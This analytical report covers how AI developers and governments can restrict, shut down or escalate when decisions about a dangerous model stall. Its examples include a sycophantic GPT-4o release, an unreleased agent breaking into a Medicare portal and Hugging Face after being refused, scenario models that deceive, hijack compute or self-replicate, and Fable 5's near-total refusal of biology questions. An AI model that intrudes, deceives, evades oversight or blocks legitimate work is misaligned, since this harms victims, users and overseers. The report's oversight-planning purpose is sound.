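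The break-even formula can also be used to choose between several measures. For each one, the expected harm is the harm it fails to prevent, p × (1 − e) × H, plus the harm it causes, S. With H at 1,000 units and invented values for e and S, the expected harm is:

| Measure | e | S | Danger at 1% | Danger at 5% | Danger at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| Restrict the dangerous function | 0.6 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 20.5 | 80.5 |
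| Vetted users only | 0.8 | 5 | 7 | 15 | 45 |
| Stop for everyone | 0.95 | 20 | 20.5 | 22.5 | 30 |

Restricting the function does the least harm when the danger is 1%, limiting access to vetted users does the least at 5%, and stopping the model for everyone does the least at 20%. A developer whose only tool is an off switch would stop the model once the danger passed about 2%, so it would do more harm than necessary by carrying on at 1% and by stopping at 5%. With the other measures available, a full stop is the best choice only above 10%, but restricting the function is worthwhile above about 0.08%.

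### OpenAI returns to an earlier GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. This change removed much of the problem. On Monday OpenAI began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

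OpenAI changed the model's instructions for a quick, partial fix and also returned to an earlier version, which fixed the problem fully but took a day. Doing both is a good pattern for an emergency. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, so each extra day exposed a very large number of people to the problem.

Returning to the old version was easy because it had been in use until a few days earlier and hardly anyone could have built anything that depended on the new one. Users lost some intended improvements, such as more recent information. A year later it would have been much harder, because customers would have adapted their software to the new version and the old one would have missed a year of fixes. Going back also doesn't help if the earlier version has the same danger. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, the company withdraws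 a model that seeks power and deceives its users, and refuses to bring back any earlier model until it knows whether that model does the same.

The more serious mistake came before the release. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but it did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision. If its default had been to hold an update back until testers' doubts were resolved, the release would have been delayed by a few days, and users would have kept the model they already had. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over such concerns even when test scores look good.

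### Fable 5 and the cost of blocked requests

With GPT-4o, OpenAI went back to an older model for everyone, while Anthropic uses an older model only for certain requests. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it used classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. It had Claude Opus 4.8 answer these requests instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions and promised to tell users each time.

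The classifiers also catch many harmless requests, as Anthropic intended. Because dangerous requests are rare, most of what the classifiers catch is probably harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company at first blocked almost all biology questions because people researching a weapon can make their questions look like ordinary medical research. The alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while the company built a more precise filter.

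The average is below 5%, but the filter affects some users far more than others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports results from organisations that tried to test Fable 5. Opus answered about 8% of the tasks in one broad set of tests, and Fable 5 refused about 35% in another. The company Vals AI reported refusals of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. A biologist would therefore hardly be able to use the model, even though a programmer might rarely see the filter.

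Having another model answer the refused questions reduces this loss considerably. Vals AI scored Fable 5 once with Opus answering those questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Its overall score barely changed, from 75.1% to 74.9%, but its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93.2% to 55.6%. A science student therefore loses much less when Opus answers a refused question than when no model does.

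*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when a model refuses questions and has no working fallback. Of the eight sets of medical questions in the study, one asks for the diagnosis of rare diseases, and Fable 5 refused 1,115 of its 1,122 questions. Opus 4.8 refused none of them and included the right diagnosis among its ten suggestions in 57% of cases. But Opus never answered in place of Fable 5. All 1,945 refusals in the study were labelled as Fable 5's, and Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that the fallback Anthropic had described was not operating.

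A likelier explanation is that nobody had switched on the fallback to another model. The researchers sent their questions through the API, the interface that lets customers' software use the model directly. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that fallback is automatic in the company's own apps, but that API customers have to set it up. Until they do, a blocked request returns the standard web code for success, along with a reason for stopping. A program that checks only for errors could pass on an empty answer without anyone noticing. By default, then, software that runs unattended gets no substitute model, although app users, who are reading the answers anyway, do.

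Customers have to test the switch to a substitute model as well as the substitute itself. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,080 harmless reasoning problems. Opus 4.8 refused only one when asked directly. With Fable 5 in front and Opus as the fallback, 43 problems went unanswered, and for 38 of them the fallback had refused too. A customer that had tested only Opus would have expected almost no unanswered problems.

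Users also need to know when a weaker model has answered, so that they can check its work more carefully. The Batch reports that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer. Anthropic had also, without telling users, limited Fable 5's help with building frontier models. It estimated that the limits affected about 0.03% of traffic, but it apologised and made them visible after complaints (Fortune, 2026).

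The filters have since become less disruptive. In August Anthropic rewrote the rules its biology classifier learns from and retrained it, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Fable 5.1, released in September, is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities but not to write exploits for them. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, its cybersecurity filter intervenes about 60% less often per session in Claude Code than the previous one. Anthropic's figures don't show how many dangerous requests now get through. Still, they suggest that a developer can start with a crude, broad filter in an emergency and narrow it over the following weeks. The developer has to have the crude filter ready beforehand, because Anthropic needed up to 18 days in June to produce a better one.

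### Phase-out, withdrawal and released weights

A phase-out suits a danger that grows slowly, such as customers' dependence on a model whose errors are hard to spot. The Pentagon took seven months to remove Claude, which suggests that a phase-out is too slow for a crisis. But a developer can announce an end date before deciding whether to withdraw the model, and cancel it if the danger turns out not to be real. The announcement gives customers a reason to start preparing, if they believe the date.

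O'Brien and colleagues discuss emergency shutdown separately because it is more likely than any limited measure to break customers' software. They warn that this could lead to deaths in some industries. The company that shuts down its model also loses money and perhaps customers, and less careful rivals may gain. They suggest that regulation, industry standards or financial incentives may have to offset these disadvantages.

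Two early shutdowns went smoothly. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it posted offensive messages, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up. Hardly anyone depended on either by then. Hardly anyone depended on Fable 5 either when Anthropic suspended it in June, three days after its release. O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to become less willing to withdraw models that many other products rely on. A developer therefore has a strong reason to release a model gradually and to act on doubts in the first days, while few people depend on it.

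Shutting down a model can mean taking it off the market, cutting the power to its machines, destroying it, or barring its return until an independent review has approved it. While a decision is stalled, only the reversible versions make sense. Destroying the model would destroy the evidence investigators need to find out what it did, and would rule out a restart if the alarm was false.

None of these measures works on a model whose weights the developer has published, since nobody can recall the copies. The developer can stop distributing the weights, and cloud companies, whose machines run most large deployments, could refuse to host the model, but people could still run private copies. If a decision about publishing weights is stalled, the default should therefore be not to publish. The developer has more control over partners who hold a copy, such as cloud companies that resell a model,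 because it can require them by contract to stop when it does.

### What the law requires

California came close to requiring an off switch. Its bill SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training. A full shutdown covered training, the model and every copy or modified version the developer controlled, but not weights held by others. Developers also had to describe in detail when they would carry out a full shutdown.

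The bill also addressed the harm of stopping. A developer would have had to consider, "as appropriate", the risk that a shutdown "could cause disruptions to critical infrastructure". The governor vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

Combining an off switch with a duty to consider the people who depend on the model was sensible, but that duty applied only when the developer was already shutting the model down. By then, a water company without a substitute can't get one in time, so the developer must either harm the company or leave the danger in place. A duty to identify such customers and test their substitutes before a crisis would help more. The definition of a shutdown also covered only a complete stop, though it would not have prevented a developer from trying lesser measures first.

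Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants or helps run critical infrastructure. Once the rules for these systems apply, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Article 15 adds that backup or fail-safe plans are one way to make these systems robust.

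Article 14's wording fits the engineers' idea of a safe state, but it is written for cases where the person pressing the button is the one using the system. If the developer of the underlying model cuts off access, the hospital's system may stop without anyone at the hospital pressing a button. Whether it stops in a safe state depends on whether its designers also planned for losing access.

Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model, including a frontier model, to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first, and the article sets no deadline for an emergency, so a company can't rely on the Commission to decide for it at short notice.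 Recall also does little about published weights, for the reason already given.

Banks have the most detailed duties to prepare for losing a supplier. Since January 2025, Article 28 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have exit strategies for digital services that support critical or important functions. They must identify alternatives and plan how to move to another supplier or back in-house, and the plans must be "sufficiently tested and reviewed periodically". A frontier model that a bank uses over the internet to detect fraud would very probably count as such a service.

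Article 30 of the Act could get in the way of an emergency halt, because it requires contracts for these services to provide for a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running while the bank moves elsewhere. This protects the bank in a dispute with its supplier, but a developer that suspends a dangerous model overnight may be breaking the contract. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to write exceptions into their contracts, so that a promise of continuous service doesn't push them to bring a dangerous model back too soon. They also suggest agreeing on refunds in advance, so that the expense doesn't influence the decision. Regulators could make clear that an exception for emergency halts is acceptable if the bank has a tested substitute.

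The EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity requires operators of energy, transport, water and health services to plan for business continuity, including backups, disaster recovery and crisis management. It doesn't require them to name a substitute for an AI model. European machinery rules are closer to the problem in one respect, because they require an emergency stop to end the dangerous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". Anyone who fits a stop button to a press or a robot arm therefore has to consider what happens after someone pushes it. The same duty would be useful for companies that connect a model to industrial equipment.

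None of these rules settles what happens to a model if the people responsible can't agree, so a developer has to write that into its own procedure.

### A procedure for a stalled decision

Each step below takes effect at its set time after a credible alarm comes in, unless someone with authority has recorded a different decision. The times are examples, and a developer should choose its own after testing how fast it and its customers can act.

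Within the first hour, the developer stops accepting new accounts, releasing updates or new functions, raising usage limits and publishing weights. This does very little harm even if the alarm is false, because nobody depends on access they don't have yet. The developer also saves the model's records, which the investigators will need.

By the fourth hour, the developer restricts the dangerous function. If the alarm concerns one kind of request, a filter sends those requests to an older model, and the developer tells users. This fallback should also be on by default for software customers, whereas Anthropic currently leaves it off unless they choose it. If nobody knows which function is dangerous, the developer stops the model from acting by itself, such as by running code or using other services, but lets it keep answering questions. Vetted defenders can keep their access if the danger comes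 from misuse by others.

During the rest of the first day, safety-critical customers move to the substitutes they have already tested. The developer contacts them first and keeps the model running for them until they have moved. Everyone else switches to an older model or goes without. In the earlier example, a sudden stop for everyone did 20 units of harm. If the move reduces this to 8, a full stop becomes better than serving only vetted users once the danger reaches 2%, instead of 10%. A full stop that would have been wrong on Monday may therefore be right on Tuesday, even though the developer has learned nothing new about the danger.

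The deadline for customers to move to a substitute has to be fixed, for example at 24 hours after the alarm if the slowest customer needed 18 hours in its last test. A customer that never tested a substitute shouldn't delay the shutdown for everyone, though the developer can give it a short extension with an end time and a named person responsible.

At the fixed time, the developer suspends the model for all customers but keeps the weights and an isolated copy for testing. Investigators should resolve most alarms before then. If a developer has one false alarm a year and investigators clear nine out of ten within a day, it will suspend the model over a false alarm about once in ten years. Customers may notice a shorter restriction more often, perhaps once a year, which also gives them practice.

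### When to stop everything at once

The steps are worth taking only if the danger is unlikely to strike during the day they take. In the example, moving customers first prevents 12 units of harm. During the move, service for vetted users leaves 20% of the danger's harm unprevented, compared with 5% under an immediate stop. With H at 1,000, an immediate stop is therefore better if the danger has more than about an 8% chance of striking that day. This calculation ignores the smaller harm to the customers who lose access during the move.

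That threshold is much lower if the model itself is the problem, because vetting users doesn't help. If the limits prevent none of the harm, an immediate stop is better once the chance that the danger occurs during the move exceeds about 1.3%.

O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario in which a customer asks a model to develop a universal antiviral drug. To get more computing power, the model secretly replaces other customers' requests with parts of its own task. Between one and two in the morning, about 15% of all requests get unrelated answers, rising to about 30% an hour later. An automatic 3% limit on unsatisfactory answers then suspends the service for everyone except a small group of essential users. By five o'clock, the security staff have worked out that someone or something has tampered with the requests. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader shuts the model down,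 as the company's plan allows.

In the scenario, only about a tenth of the wrong answers reach a person who could mark them, because software handles the rest. If the 3% limit counts marked answers as a share of all answers, complaints about the fault would be only 1.5% in the first hour and would not reach the limit until nearly a third of all answers were wrong. A limit based on complaints is therefore slow to detect faults in automated use. The essential users also kept getting wrong answers for hours after the others had lost the service. An ambulance dispatcher might be better off with no model than with one that is wrong about one time in seven, so an exemption for essential users should end when the answers are unreliable.

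The developer should also skip the steps when it can't trust its own limits. In another scenario, attackers use a leaked rival model to get past a company's filters faster than it can repair them. The company considers keeping service for approved customers but decides against it because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. The developer faces a similar problem if it can't tell which accounts are affected, or if harm spreads faster than staff can follow it. O'Brien and colleagues recall that a faulty trading program cost the American firm Knight Capital $440 million in less than an hour in 2012. A procedure that gives people four hours to restrict a function would have been too slow.

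After such a stop, critical customers can't count on switching to an older model as they normally would, because it may have the same fault and the developer won't know until it tests that model too. They should therefore also rehearse working with ordinary software and by hand in advance.

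## Which escalations should happen automatically when a decision is stalled?

A security team that has shut down a misbehaving model at night still has to decide whom to tell, and it may suspect that the model has left something running on computers the company doesn't own. People will probably call whatever the team does next escalation, but the word has two meanings. One is reporting upward, which means passing a problem to a higher authority, such as senior management, the board, a regulator or a government. The other is a forceful response, which means acting against others' systems, for instance by disabling a rival's data centre or disconnecting networks.

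If nobody decides in time whether to report a problem, the report should go up automatically. An unnecessary report usually wastes a few people's time, while a missing one can leave a victim exposed for months. Force should wait until someone with the authority to use it has explicitly approved it, because it can harm people who have nothing to do with the danger, and their governments may retaliate.

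### How long Australia waited

On 18 June 2026, which was early on 19 June in Australia, an unreleased OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicines in an internal test. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a portal with statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The delay had three parts:

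| Stage | Australian dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI didn't know | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI knew but hadn't told Australia | 12 August at the latest to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| OpenAI had told the agency, but the prime minister's office didn't know | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

The second stage was a stalled decision. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the response "was not good enough" and that it is better to inform people even with partial information (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026)). Asked why the company hadn't gone to ministers, he said staff had seen a technical problem and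 wanted to contact technical people (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*). Nobody seems to have decided to withhold the information from Australia. Under a rule that a first report goes out automatically after 72 hours, whatever the state of the investigation, Australia would have been told at least 26 days earlier.

Such a rule wouldn't have shortened the first stage, because nobody had yet noticed a breach to report. OpenAI has since begun monitoring its training in real time, which Kwon said had allowed it to alert the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours.

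The third stage took place within the government. OpenAI had written to an address where the public can report security flaws, and Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened the email almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. Its specialists began testing the claim on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. They told the country's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline that evening. The minister's advisers heard on Thursday. The prime minister's office heard on Saturday, as did the AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up earlier that year. One of the minister's staff had suggested telling the institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

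In July, by contrast, the victim found the breach itself. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems a few days earlier. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face is a technology company with a capable security team, but Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Automatic reporting therefore matters most to victims with weak security, who may have no other way to find out.

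The Medicare breach happened before the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI found it only because that attack prompted a review of old records (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). If the company had noticed in June that a model had worked around a refusal, it would have had about three weeks' warning before the larger attack.

### What should trigger a report?

A rule for automatically reporting serious incidents has to define them, and there is no agreed definition. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, examines cases where people can no longer adequately constrain a general-purpose AI system that acts by itself. It finds no clear thresholds for when such a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. It recommends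 that developers write and practise escalation procedures, and that governments consider making reports mandatory.

Damage is a poor threshold for automatic escalation. Services Australia marked the Medicare breach as low impact, and the deputy prime minister later called the impact relatively minor. Both were right about the files, but an AI system had been refused and had broken in anyway, without being asked to. If escalation had depended on damage, the people who most needed to know this would not have been told. A rule based on behaviour would require a report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission, evades its monitors, or copies itself somewhere its developer didn't put it.

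Some alarms won't match any description written in advance. For these, the stall itself can trigger escalation. If a team can't explain an alarm within, say, 24 hours, the alarm goes up a level even if nobody thinks it is serious. This prevents delays in reporting, which often happen because the team disagrees about how serious an alarm is.

Few governments require any of this. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, notes that no American federal law makes AI companies report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, although some states have passed such laws. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September sets no reporting deadlines and doesn't oblige them to inform regulators. A presidential task force is working on reporting mechanisms but isn't a regulator. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which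 OpenAI says it would welcome. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, podcast host Rob Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in the newly elected Congress might support mandatory incident reporting and "kill switches". Large majorities may be necessary, because overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

### What automatic reports cost

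Most alarms are false, including about four in five in the earlier example. With the same figures, 20 developers that reported every alarm would send about 26 reports a year, of which about five would be real. A small office could handle that, but the number grows quickly if the rule also covers every blocked attempt to leave a sandbox. A company penalised for reporting too little but not for reporting too much will report everything. Under rules of that kind, American banks, casinos and other financial businesses together file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year, and officials can't study most of them closely. Developers should therefore count and summarise routine blocked attempts, and report individually only those incidents in which a safeguard failed or nobody can explain the alarm.

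Leaks are a more serious drawback. OpenAI explained in its email that outsiders could run commands on the Medicare server without a password, and the portal stayed online for another five days. Anyone who had seen the email in that time could have looked for the same way in. The technical details should go only to the people who will repair the flaw, while ministers and regulators get a summary. But a victim may also want secrecy to avoid embarrassment. Before the breach became public, the agency's head of cybersecurity wanted OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without mutual consent. The developer should therefore report to an independent body at the same time as it tells the victim.

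Officials with little information may also give a hasty order, as they arguably did in June, when a report of a jailbreak led within a day to the directive against two Anthropic models. Knowing this gives developers a reason to wait until they understand the facts before reporting, as Kwon said OpenAI had. It would help if first reports separated what people observed from what they suspect and gave a time for the next update. The office that receives the reports also needs staff who can judge them. The American government's testing centre for AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, according to Delo. A law could also make any emergency order based on a first report expire after three days unless officials renew it with evidence.

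Even with these drawbacks, the break-even probability for a report is low. Suppose a report does 0.1 units of harm in wasted time, the danger would do 1,000 units, and the warning would prevent a twentieth of that. Reporting is then justified if the danger is more than 0.2% likely. If leaks and hasty orders raise the harm from reporting to 5 units, the threshold becomes 10%, still below the 19% chance that an alarm in the earlier example is real.

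A report can also stall higher up, so each level needs its own deadline and has to confirm receipt. If the chief executive doesn't answer within an hour, the report goes to a named board member. If an agency doesn't answer within a few hours, someone telephones its duty officer. The developer's own halt should go ahead on schedule in the meantime, because otherwise a manager could postpone a shutdown by asking the board about it.

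### Why force should wait

On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live warning system at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, and screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Missile crews went on higher alert and fighter aircraft took off. So did the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president wasn't on board. Officers checked directly with the warning satellites and radars, which showed no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

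On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he couldn't be certain. He expected an American attack to begin with far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The system had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as rocket engines. Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and Soviet commanders might have waited for radar confirmation anyway, so it is hard to say how close the world came to war.

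In both cases information moved up the chain of command quickly while the weapons stayed where they were. The risk of waiting was acceptable partly because both countries had missiles on submarines that would survive a first strike, so a president who waited for proof could still retaliate. Every warning of a nuclear attack so far has been false. The record therefore shows how dangerous an automatic response would have been, but not how much harm waiting could do when a warning is real.

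The formula leads to a similar conclusion about attacks on AI projects. Suppose a dangerous model in a foreign data centre would do 1,000 units of harm. Bombing the data centre would prevent half of that harm, but has a one in five chance of starting a war that does 2,000 units. The expected harm of the strike is 400 units, so it breaks even only if the alarm is 80% likely to be real. A 19% chance is far below that.

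Some of the AI alarms of 2026, unlike the nuclear ones, were about intrusions that really happened, so the likelier mistake is misjudging intent. If agents like OpenAI's got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that the attack wasn't deliberate, the researcher Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, writes for the Union of Concerned Scientists that an intrusion into a nuclear command system could lead to nuclear escalation. She notes that the 2022 American nuclear policy suggests the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks, possibly including cyberattacks.

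AI may also mislead the people deciding how to respond. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) cites research in which some language models, including one from China's DeepSeek, leaned towards recommending nuclear weapons in simulated crises. It also mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly started a war between the United States and China in the spring. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that AI can speed up a crisis and overwhelm decision-makers with information. An official who has ten minutes and too many reports is more likely to approve whatever the system suggests, so a rule requiring someone's approval isn't enough unless that person also has time and an independent source to check, as the officers had in 1979.

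### Deterrence by sabotage

One influential proposal gives force a regular role. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, warns that one state could use far more capable AI to dominate all others, or could lose control of it. Rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Since every state can expect this, none should attempt such a project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think the great powers are already in this position.

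In their scheme, states would begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then openly attack a data centre's power or cooling, and bomb the building only if all that failed. To prevent misunderstandings, governments would make these steps known in advance, put large data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough to know that an ordinary commercial service isn't a bid for dominance.

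Critics include the forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), and the RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). The main objection is that nuclear deterrence threatens punishment for a visible attack, whereas a saboteur would have to act beforehand, on a guess about a project's progress. Sabotage might also achieve little, since a developer can keep copies of its weights and spread its computing over many sites. A missile strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

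Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that deterrence has worked before without exact red lines, and that a project on this scale would be hard to hide from foreign intelligence services. They also think an international agreement to limit AI would need a threat behind it. The original paper addresses the danger of war with gradual steps, which are meant to keep states from resorting to missiles.

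The point about agreements is good, since a treaty without consequences for cheating wouldn't achieve much. The reply about red lines is weaker. Anthropic has changed its own definition of a highly capable model this year, despite full access to its models and records. A foreign intelligence service would have to make the same judgment from outside, perhaps within weeks. The gradual steps help only if the other side can tell which step it is on, and a country whose power station fails during a crisis may not know whether the attacker will stop there.

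Deterrence also creates pressure to make force automatic, because a threat is more convincing if nobody can back out. But an automatic attack would also go ahead on a false alarm, and the proposal doesn't require attacks to be automatic. A data centre can't move, and training a frontier model takes weeks or months, so an undecided government can usually wait another day. Some people expect that AI systems could soon improve their successors so quickly that a day would matter. Even then, a government would first need better evidence than an alarm, because a mistaken attack might persuade the other side to hide its projects and speed them up.

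### When waiting is not safe

Waiting is hardest to justify when an AI system is copying itself from one network to another while officials disagree. Suppose it runs on 100 computers and the number doubles every two hours. After 24 hours it would be on about 400,000. A response such as telephoning each owner would have worked at the start but would be hopeless a day later.

The closest experience is with computer worms, ordinary programs that spread by themselves. In 2017 a security researcher slowed the WannaCry worm, which had disrupted British hospitals, by registering a web address he found in its code. Copies that could reach the address stopped spreading. He harmed no one and needed no permission. But Welchia, a worm released in 2003 that removed another worm from infected computers and installed the missing security patch, spread so aggressively that it clogged networks.

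In 2021, after attackers had left hidden access tools on thousands of mail servers, the FBI got a court's permission to delete the tools from hundreds of privately owned servers in the United States without asking the owners first. The warrant limited the FBI to a specific kind of file, and it left the rest of each system alone.

An automatic response can therefore cover more than the developer's own machines, as long as the people affected, or a court acting for them, have agreed in advance. Beyond that point somebody has to approve each step:

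| Action | Who bears the harm | If nobody decides in time |
|---|---|---|
| The developer stops its model and cancels the model's passwords and access keys | The developer and its customers | It happens |
| The developer warns the affected organisations and other developers | Hardly anyone | It happens |
| Cloud and network companies isolate infected machines under their contracts | Customers who accepted this when they signed | It happens, and ends after 24 hours unless someone renews it |
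| Police remove the program from private computers in their own country | Owners who haven't agreed | It waits for a judge, who is on call day and night |
| A government disconnects a large part of its own network | Hospitals, shops and everyone else who is online | It waits for approval by a named official |
| A government acts on computers in another country | Foreign owners, and everyone if the other side retaliates | It waits for approval by the head of government |

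The first three rows contain most of the measures that would slow the spread. If those fail, the hardest decision is the fifth row, disconnecting a country's network. This can cut people off from emergency services, and a system that has already crossed the border would continue to spread elsewhere. But the step may only help if it is taken within hours, so the rule can make the power to decide pass down a list. If the responsible minister hasn't answered within half an hour, a deputy may decide, then another named official. Someone must still approve the action, but one missing person can't block it. For cases where the officials have all answered and disagree, the rule should name one person whose decision counts, and the others can record their objections.

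The default would still be wrong if the danger were real, the contracts too narrow, and the official in charge too cautious. Automatic disconnection would avoid this, but any false alarm, or any attacker who imitates a spreading system, could then switch off the network. A government could reduce both risks by letting companies agree in advance to isolate more kinds of machines, and by practising the decision with the people on the list.

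Experts cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* propose similar limits between states. They would put nuclear systems off limits, require human control over consequential cyberattacks, and set up a hotline for incidents with autonomous AI. The US and China have promised to set up the hotline.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

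Presidents Trump and Xi ended their Washington summit on 25 September by agreeing to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

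War on the Rocks describes similar links between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two countries set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the United States used it to avoid misunderstandings during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 they agreed to add Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange notices about arms control, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centers' role to cyber crises. Such arrangements don't bind anyone. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that it had provided under a European agreement.

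The September agreement shows that both governments want to be able to warn each other, and it gives officials a reason to meet. It doesn't define an incident, specify who will answer at either end, or include any means of verification or enforcement. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements don't explain what either side should do after an alert.

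Experts suggest different thresholds in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would have met the first threshold but not the second. The first suits a channel between technical staff, who can look into minor cases without alarming anyone. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says communication should quickly reach the two leaders if an incident involves nuclear command systems.

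The larger gap is that neither government can pass on information it doesn't have. Al-Sayed points out that the Cold War centres worked with information about the states' own weapons, whereas private companies build frontier models. She thinks a similar channel for AI would be pointless unless states also regulate the companies. Triolo also thinks both countries first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. If an OpenAI agent had broken into a Chinese portal in June and the company had behaved as it did towards Australia, the White House might have learned of it from Beijing.

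Progress since September has been slow. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a direct channel for reporting serious incidents but didn't say whether it was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the two leaders announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). None of the reports from the meeting mention the channel opening.

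Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had also agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If so, both governments accept the default proposed here for the use of force. But Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that Xi had called for AI to remain under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes both accounts. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work. Bessent's wording would also allow an officer to approve a machine's proposal within seconds.

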